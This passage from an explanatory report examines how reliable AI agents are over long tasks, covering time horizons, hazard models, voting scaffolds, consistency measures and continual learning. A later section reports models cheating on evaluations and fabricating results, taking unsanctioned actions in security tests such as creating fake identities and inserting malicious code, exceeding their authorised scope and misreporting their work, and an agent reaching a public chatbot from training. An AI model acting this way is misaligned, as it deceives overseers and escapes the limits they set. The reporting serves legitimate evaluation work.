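| Claude Opus 4.6, larger suite | 719 min | 231 min | about 70 min | 0.10 |

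The prediction works well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but badly for the two Opus models, which fail much more often on fairly short tasks than a constant hazard implies. Until March 2026, an error in METR's fitting procedure made the curves too shallow and the 80% horizons generally too short. This contributed to the low figure for Opus 4.5, but it doesn't affect the figures for Opus 4.6, which METR calculated after the correction.

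### Why the 80% horizons are so short

Small error rates matter partly because of how METR fits its curve. It uses only two numbers to describe an agent's performance on everything from one-second tasks to day-long ones. If the agent fails a few very easy tasks, the whole curve becomes shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. METR tested this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to over two hours.

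Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length. A rough correction for such errors gives Opus 4.6 horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes. This raises the ratio from 0.10 to 0.17, but that is still only about half of what Ord's model predicts.

Differences between tasks could explain the rest, as Ord anticipated in a footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half the tasks in a suite, which suit it badly, and 40 hours on the other half. The hazard rate is constant within every task, but across the whole suite the 50% horizon is 102 minutes and the 80% horizon is 14.5 minutes, a ratio of 0.14. The unsuitable tasks cause nearly all the early failures, and most successes at longer lengths come from the suitable ones.

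METR's data contain such differences. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed the larger suite in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that when an agent attempted a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If an agent's chance of success depended only on its ability and the task's length, we would expect mixed results more often.

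Another possibility is that the hazard rate falls as an agent gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival, which allows the hazard rate to change:

success rate = e^(−(t/λ)^κ).

The scale λ sets how long the agent typically lasts. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant, and if κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people it was 0.37. With a κ of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. He suggested that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, while models keep making random errors.

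Hamilton also found that more powerful models had lower hazard rates overall but no consistent difference in κ. He took this to mean that scaling reduces errors but does not help models become more dependable as a task goes on. He acknowledged that his data on weaker models were sparse. Developers also keep most of these models' parameter counts secret, so his comparison is better evidence about capability than about size.

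The result persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The large gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons had led him to expect a κ closer to the human value, so he was still puzzled that Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other models.

### What repeated attempts add

A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same kind of curve as a falling hazard. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that no amount of data on single attempts can tell them apart. With a suitable mixture of tasks, even a hazard that rises during each task could produce a curve like the one for Opus 4.6.

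Repeated attempts at the same task show whether an agent's hazard, its rate of failure over time, is constant, falling or rising. If the hazard is constant, the agent is as likely to succeed at a one-hour task twice in a row as to succeed at a two-hour task once. If the hazard falls, the two-hour success is more likely, because the agent is less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first. If the hazard rises, two one-hour successes are more likely.

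Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models on the original suite, the results suggested a rising one. On the newer suite, the evidence for a rising hazard was mixed, and it disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The test assumes that the mixture of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. A rising hazard could therefore mean that mistakes compound, or only that the difficulty for agents grows faster than the time people need.

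Zhao cites a related measurement of pass^4, the chance that four attempts at a task all succeed. If the rate of failure were constant within each task, as the half-life model assumes, agents' 50% horizon for pass^4 would be a quarter of their ordinary 50% horizon. It was only about 2.4 times shorter on average, so agents repeat their successes more consistently than the model predicts.

These findings weaken Hamilton's conclusion that agents get safer as they go, but they don't establish the opposite. Experiments that stop the same task at several points would be a better test.

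### How far the latest horizons can be trusted

Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon in METR's March 2026 analysis. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. None is longer than 30 hours. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven.

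The original estimate for Opus 4.5 was already very uncertain, at 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warned against drawing conclusions from small differences between models. It added that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, since it comes from the same two-number curve.

Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI either. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Improving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than improving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

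The airline would care most about success rates of 99% or more, but the data are almost no help in estimating horizons at that level. Given Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while METR's curve implies about 20 seconds. Ord notes that the Weibull curve typically gives a figure one-twentieth of METR's, although the two fit the data about equally well. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. METR's current suite also has no tasks that involve conversation with a person, which is what the airline's agent spends its time on.

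### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to avoid the p^n decline in success rate without using a better model. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. An agent that averages one error per thousand moves has practically no chance of completing them all without a mistake.

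Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for each move. The prompt contains a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position, which go into the next prompt. Because each prompt contains only the information needed for one move, it doesn't grow as the task goes on.

MAKER also asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has probability p on each vote and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

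1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If a model is right on 99.9% of steps, requiring a lead of three votes reduces its error rate from one in a thousand to about one in a billion, which gives it a 99.9% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake. If the model were right on only 99% of steps, a lead of three would give it a 34% chance, but a lead of four would raise that to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting remains practical on very long tasks.

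The team used gpt-4.1-mini, a relatively small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, and required a lead of three votes. The system solved the puzzle without an error. More advanced reasoning models had similar error rates on single moves in the team's tests and would have cost far more. The result is strong evidence that a larger model isn't always necessary for reliability, although MAKER used more than three million model calls in place of a larger model.

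Voting works only if the errors are mostly random. When the team ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. Some errors in the full run were less independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce shared errors, MAKER discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time.

The steps must also be small enough to compare. Two calls will often give exactly the same answer if each chooses one move, but rarely if each writes a hundred, so the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per call. Someone also has to know how to divide the task. The Towers of Hanoi is unusually easy to divide because the position of the disks contains all the information the next call needs.

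METR's typical example of a long task is very different. It involves debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An airline refund falls somewhere between the two. The agent could take separate votes on the fare class, the reason for the cancellation and the amount owed, as long as it issued the refund only once. But if the fare rules are ambiguous and the model tends to misread them in the same way, most votes will be for the same wrong amount.

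## Do larger and more capable models make more reliable agents?

The small model that solved the Towers of Hanoi needed over three million calls and a scaffold built for that one puzzle. An airline would rather buy a better model that makes fewer mistakes by itself. Larger models carry out long routine tasks more accurately, and newer ones estimate their own chances of success better. But an agent still often succeeds at a task on one attempt and fails on the next, and some of the most capable agents have gone beyond what their instructions allowed.

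In 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues argued in *Nature* that language models become less reliable as they become larger and more instructable. Later models more often gave plausible wrong answers to difficult questions, which earlier models had often avoided. The study tested chat models that predated reasoning models, and it tested them on single questions. Studies since then have measured tool-using agents over repeated attempts, with more mixed results.

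### Four dimensions and twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues took their idea of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers care about how a system fails as well as how often. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure these with twelve scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures for the airline's agent |
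|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at the same refund all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the attempts use the same kinds of action |
| | Order of actions | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | How well the agent copes when its tools fail |
| | Environment | How well it copes when, say, the database changes its date format |
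| | Wording | How well it copes when a customer phrases a request differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether it succeeds 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure |
| | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident about its successes than its failures |
| | Brier score | How close its confidence comes to the actual results |
| Safety | Compliance | How often it completes a task without breaking a rule |
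| | Harm | How mild its violations are when it does break one |

The formula for outcome consistency starts from the agent's success rate on a single task, p. The variance of a result that is either success or failure is p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives

outcome consistency = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

The final score is the average over all tasks.

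| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.81 |

An agent that succeeds 20% of the time also scores 0.36 for consistency, and one that always fails scores 1. This complicates comparisons between strong and weak models. If a better model raises the success rate on a hard task from 5% to 50%, the agent's consistency on that task falls from 0.81 to 0.

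Predictability would let the airline decide which requests a clerk should check. Suppose two agents are each right 90% of the time. One always reports 90% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the mistakes. The other reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, so the airline could catch every error by checking only the low-confidence cases. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The first agent scores 0.91 and the second scores 0.99.

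The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm that does:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity).

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one has a severity of 1. An agent with a minor violation in 10% of its tasks therefore gets the same safety score, 0.975, as an agent with a serious violation in 2.5% of its tasks. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because good average behaviour can hide a rare catastrophe. The separate safety score can also hide one, because frequent minor violations and rarer serious ones can produce the same score.

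### What 15 models showed

The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. Every agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the developer allowed that setting. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, or changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

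Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The team suggests that reliability is easier to improve on τ-bench because its agents choose from a small set of well-defined actions, while an agent on the open web can go wrong in more ways.

Most agents coped well with broken tools and altered data formats. Rewording the task caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a completely different search. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. That makes them harder to audit, since an agent may follow different sequences of steps to issue two identical refunds.

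Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, so the 2024 complaint about confident wrong answers is partly out of date. On the airline tasks, however, every agent was still badly overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved, modestly. Most agents' confidence ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures on these tasks, though those of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were somewhat better. With the other models, an airline that sent low-confidence refunds to a clerk would catch no more errors than if it chose refunds at random.

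Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but consistency often didn't. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model can solve a task in several ways and doesn't always use the same one. Larger models were still more reliable on average across the dimensions. Reasoning models were also generally more reliable than others, but they weren't significantly more consistent on τ-bench or more predictable on GAIA.

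One weakness of the consistency finding is that a small model may score well partly because it fails the same difficult tasks every time. The team gives this as a likely reason some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

The comparison's other weakness is that it uses product categories to stand in for size. The companies don't publish these models' parameter counts, so the team sorted them into efficient, frontier and reasoning models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, counts as efficient, while GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, counts as frontier. Differences between the groups may therefore come from age, training or reasoning rather than size. The comparison can help an airline choose between products, but it can't show the effect of adding parameters alone.

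The tests were also small. Five attempts at 26 tasks make 130 conversations, and an agent that broke a rule in 1% of conversations would have a 27% chance of completing them all without a violation. Five attempts also inflate outcome consistency, because they can't split evenly and sometimes all end the same way by luck. An agent with a 50% chance of success should score 0 but would average 0.2. The team used only one scaffold for each set of tasks and had another language model, GPT-4o, identify violations.

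### Would a good enough model be reliable anyway?

A model that never failed would be perfectly consistent, as Rabanser and colleagues accept, but a model that keeps improving at a fixed job has to become fairly consistent well before its accuracy reaches 100%. Because the average of a set of squared numbers is never smaller than the square of the numbers' average, an agent with an average success rate of a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is only 0.04 at an accuracy of 60%, but it is 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

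The same reasoning doesn't apply to safety. In τ-bench, an attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller gave a booking reference. The result is correct because the caller was the real customer, but the next caller may have guessed the reference. An agent could score 100% and still skip the identity check every time.

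### How long can a larger model keep going?

Open model families come closer than commercial products to isolating the effect of size. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. An airline's agent does similar work when it adds up fares, taxes and fees.

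All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. At a constant error rate, that would mean about one error in every 22 turns, far more than on the first turn. So the models made mistakes more often as the task went on.

Larger models kept going for clearly longer than smaller ones, and the gains didn't appear to shrink with size. Sinha and colleagues did not try to fit a scaling law because each model family had at most four sizes. Missing knowledge in the smaller models does not explain the gains, since most of them could already do a single step almost perfectly. The researchers suggest that a larger network may carry out the same calculation in several places at once, which reduces errors. Combining several answers from one model did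 not produce the same improvement.

To find out why accuracy fell, the team replaced the answers in earlier turns with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, larger models did better. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect, so the length of the conversation alone did little to reduce their accuracy.

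When the earlier answers contained mistakes, the models made more mistakes of their own. Larger models, including those with more than 200 billion parameters, were no less prone to this. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They think it happens because a language model learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

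When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the right result instead of continuing a pattern. The software also deleted their reasoning after each turn, so it may have influenced them less. Deleting old turns helped models without reasoning as well, but telling them to check their work did not fully remove the influence of earlier mistakes. An airline can't delete every old turn, though, because its agent may need to remember what the customer said or what it has already found in the database.

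In another test, the models received many words at once and had to return the final total. The team looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Reasons before answering? | Longest list |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 6 words at most |
| Kimi K2 (about 1 trillion parameters) | no | 6 words at most |
| DeepSeek R1 | yes | over 100 words |
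| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 120 words |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | yes | 432 words |
| GPT-5 | yes | 2,176 words |

DeepSeek R1 is the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, so the large difference between them did not come from adding parameters. If every step carried the same risk of error, a limit of six words would mean about one error in 27 steps, and GPT-5's result would mean one in 10,000. Taking a majority vote over several final totals helped only slightly, which is consistent with MAKER's success because MAKER used a vote on every move.

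Adding numbers is much simpler than most of an agent's work, and an airline would give its agent a calculator for it. Sinha and colleagues accept that a model could do well on their task and still fail at real ones. But they also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including GAIA and a simulated online shop.

### Are the remaining errors random or systematic?

How easily engineers can correct a model's errors depends on whether it makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided errors into a systematic part and a random part:

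error = bias² + variance.

The bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and the variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as the variance divided by the total error. Suppose the airline owes a customer $200:

| What the agent pays | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
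| Always $180 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| $180 or $220, equally often | 0 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| $170 or $190, equally often | 400 | 100 | 500 | 0.2 |

When an agent always pays $20 too little, engineers can look for a single cause. If it instead pays too much as often as too little, they can have it calculate the amount several times and use the average.

Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and several Qwen3 models the same questions, repeating each question at least 30 times. The questions covered science, general knowledge and AI safety, and some of the models also fixed software bugs. For tasks without a numerical answer, they used equivalent formulas based on the probabilities of the answers or on which software tests the model's code passed.

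The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions, partly because harder questions take longer. To separate length from difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more random.

As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions at every level of difficulty, and they improved fastest on the hardest. The share of errors that were random fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. Where it rose, larger models had reduced systematic errors faster than random ones.

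A larger model can be more reliable even if random errors make up a larger share of its total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has a squared bias of 10 and a variance of 20. The random share rises from 40% to 67%, but the variance halves and the total error falls by 70%.

In a more artificial experiment, the team trained transformers of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias again fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved more quickly at identifying the right target than at staying on course over many steps.

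These results fit those of Sinha and colleagues, who found that larger models became more dependable at an easy step, adding one number. The results may also help explain why Rabanser and colleagues found so little improvement in consistency on longer, harder agent tasks. An airline using a larger model should get steadier results on routine refunds, but the model's mistakes in complicated disputes may be harder to predict.

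Averaging can reduce random errors. When Hägele and colleagues combined the probabilities from several answers by OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Combining eight answers, for example, would cut a variance of 400 to 50. The researchers note that combining answers is impractical once an agent acts in the world, because it usually can't undo an action and try again.

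A larger reasoning budget also made errors slightly less random in all the models except Sonnet 4. This comparison differs from the one between longer and shorter attempts, so the two findings need not conflict. An unusually long attempt within the same budget may be a sign that the model has gone wrong, while a larger budget gives it more room to find and correct mistakes.

The experiments did not test what happens when developers reward the wrong thing, which is an important source of systematic error. Every task had a clear right answer, so training a model to score well meant training it to do what people wanted. When the reward is wrong, a better model may only become better at getting it. Hägele and colleagues expect this kind of error to dominate as other kinds shrink.

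### Do capable agents keep to their instructions?

Rabanser and colleagues checked agents on the airline tasks for unauthorised changes, wrong payments, missing identity checks and cases in which a customer talked the agent out of a policy. Recent leading models had markedly lower violation rates than older ones, and the most capable model from each company had that company's best compliance score. Wrong amounts remained the most common problem. Most violations were of low or moderate severity.

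Tests on longer and more technical tasks have been less reassuring. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes cheating as breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes, and says METR normally counts such attempts as failures. With the attempts counted that way, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, about the same as that of Claude Opus 4.6. With them counted as successes, it was more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

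The estimate therefore changed by a factor of at least 24, depending only on how METR treated the cheating. In its documentation for the model, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as R&D World reports. METR had access to the model's unedited reasoning, which may have made cheating easier to detect, so the comparison with other models is less certain, although the cheating itself is not in doubt.

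The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. We can't rank the models by these counts without knowing how many tests each one took.

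The evidence on OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, is mixed. OpenAI, which was judging its own product, reports that Astra is better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. But the AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two findings could both be right, because a model can obey its limits more often in general and still break them more often in one kind of task.

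Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse in OpenAI's own tests. On September 28, 2026, the company said it had shelved the model's planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first, and that in some tests it misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

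The model was also more capable at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Jain thinks it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it keep trying when it meets obstacles. The airline has the same problem. If the database rejects a refund, a good agent should check whether it has mistyped the booking reference, but it should not look for another way to pay the customer.

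This helps explain how violations could fall on τ-bench while the most capable models were overstepping their limits elsewhere. The airline tasks are fairly short, the prompt states the rules, and the tools can do little beyond looking up and changing bookings. The agents that overstepped were mostly working on long software or security tasks, where an agent has more ways around an obstacle and more reason to use one. The τ-bench results are therefore a better guide for an airline that gives its refund agent a few narrow tools than for one that also lets the agent write code and use the web.

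These cases are evidence about capability and training, not size, because outsiders don't know how many parameters the models have. By OpenAI's account, GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Sol and better at staying within its scope, while GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable still but worse at staying within its scope. OpenAI plans to investigate what went wrong and keep refining the model.

The airline can also enforce some rules outside the model. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a policy that forbids refunds above $500 without a supervisor's approval. If the scaffold checks the amount, a larger refund can't go through by mistake, whichever model the airline uses. But technical limits can have gaps. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training (based on a different model than GPT-6.1 Astra) contacted a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant the agent to work offline. According to Mint,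 monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions. An airline's agent that receives a thousand requests a day would handle about a hundred in two and a half hours.

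## Which new ideas are said to be missing, and how have those claims fared?

Hotz, who thought OpenAI had run out of ideas, predicted on Latent Space that developers would train smaller models for longer. He wanted somebody to "put 10 LLMs in a room" and have them discuss an answer before giving it. He also argued that models should write programs the way people do, since no programmer types out a whole program and expects it to run the first time.

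Two of these suggestions became common practice. Developers now train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule calls for, and coding agents run their programs, read the error messages and revise. The discussion among ten models has been adopted only in modified form. A reasoning model writes out and checks its steps before it answers, but without input from other models. MAKER combines many answers by counting votes, with no discussion.

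None of the three suggestions requires a larger model, but all of them use more computation. Hotz did not object to that, since he praised "The Bitter Lesson" in the same interview. He objected to the way models learn. He said that a model that learns to predict the internet will always give "mid" answers, and cited chatbots' rap lyrics as evidence. Adding parameters doesn't change what a model is trained to do, but reinforcement learning does.

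### Sutskever, LeCun and Marcus

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, made the best-known case for new ideas in November 2025. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling as a low-risk investment because more compute and data gave a better model. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubted that a 100-fold increase in scale would transform what models can do. So he expected another age of research, "just with big computers".

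The main defect, in his view, is that models generalise much worse than people. He described a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when told about the second. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practises for 100. Companies may make this worse by designing reinforcement-learning tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on. An airline's agent trained this way could score well on simulated refunds but mishandle customers' requests during the first real strike.

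Sutskever doesn't think evolution explains the whole difference. It may have prepared people to see and move, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that. Since people also learn these reliably from few examples, he concludes that they have a better general method of learning. He adds that human neurons may do more computation than we think. If so, part of what is missing could be scale.

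Sutskever says he has ideas about a better method but can't discuss them, so nobody else can test them. He also has a financial interest in the answer, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to pursue a different approach. He argues that $3 billion is enough. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current wave of AI in 2012, needed only two chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after researchers had validated it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed.

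Sutskever's position is more moderate than the interview's title suggests. He later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

Yann LeCun went further before leaving Meta in 2025, saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). His new company, AMI Labs, is working on models that predict the consequences of actions. In 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for similar models, along with systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, he calls the belief in pure scaling a "religion".

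Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and says that language models may reach general intelligence, however one defines it, before any alternative is ready. Google DeepMind, which builds leading language models, announced in early 2025 that it would also pursue an alternative, large models that simulate the world.

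### Learning after deployment

Sutskever considers learning on the job essential. He imagines a very capable system as a bright 15-year-old who knows little at first and then learns a profession. A clerk who is told on Monday that the refund rules have changed still knows on Tuesday, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) notes that providers update deployed models centrally every few weeks or months, rather than after each conversation.

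The main obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*. Training a model on a new refund rule can damage its knowledge of geography, because the model uses the same parameters for many purposes. Making the model larger may not help. *CLaaS* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger language models forgot more.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by changing only a few parameters at a time. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, they replaced one feed-forward block with a memory of a million slots, each containing a key and a value, both lists of numbers. For each token, the layer finds the 32 slots whose keys match best and adds up their values, weighting better matches more heavily. It does this four times in parallel. The researchers compare the design to a mixture of experts with a very large number of tiny ones.

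Training every slot that a new fact uses would still cause forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar or general knowledge. The team therefore looked for slots that the new text uses often and ordinary text uses rarely. They gave each slot a score:

score = (c / total reads) × ln((B + 1) / (b + 1))

Here c is the number of times the model reads the slot while processing the new text, and "total reads" is the number of reads across all slots. B is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (1,000), and b is the number of those batches on which the model reads the slot.

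Suppose a new refund rule causes 10,000 reads. One slot accounts for 200 of them, but 990 of the 1,000 ordinary batches also use it, so its score is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. Another slot accounts for only 50 reads, but just five ordinary batches use it, so it scores 0.005 × 5.1 = 0.026, more than 100 times as much. The software then adjusts the values in the 500 highest-scoring slots and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

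Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and then tested it on unrelated questions, where its score fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when they instead adjusted all the parameters of an ordinary model, and by 71% when they used LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two.

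A replication on another model was less favourable. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion parameters and trained it on medical exam questions:

| Method | Medical exam | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% |
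| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% |
| All parameters | 39.8% | 16.3% |

The sparse method forgot almost nothing but learned about half as much. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also reports little forgetting, and finds that the balance between learning and forgetting depends on the task and on how the slots are chosen.

All these experiments used small models and mostly taught them facts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can let the model look up facts instead. They hope the method will eventually let agents learn skills from their own mistakes, but they have not tested that.

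In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) show that more conventional methods are far from solving the problem. They taught a model with 4 billion parameters 20 invented facts in sequence, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled. When they trained it by repeating a single statement of each fact, by the end it answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied examples of each fact, it answered 46% correctly. The original model scored 91% when the relevant fact was in its prompt, though the marking was more lenient.

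Even when the repeatedly trained model could no longer use a fact in any answer, the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the increase in probability it had gained from training. This is of little use to an airline, because its customers see only the answers.

An airline also needs its agent to forget some things, such as a fare rule that no longer applies. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one model and found that none was best at everything. Methods that rewrite the prompt learned fast but did badly when the task changed. One of them improved by almost 40% on financial questions and lost nearly all of that gain after moving to biology. Methods in which the model learns from a copy of itself accumulated knowledge more steadily but were slow to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning updated facts best but was sensitive to errors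 in the reward.

The comparison suggests that prompts and databases can't fully replace changing the parameters after deployment, at least for a model with 8 billion parameters. But as *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out, every test report, security review and external approval applies to one exact set of parameters. If an airline measures its agent's pass^5 on Monday and the agent learns from Monday's customers, the result no longer describes the model in use on Tuesday.

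### World models

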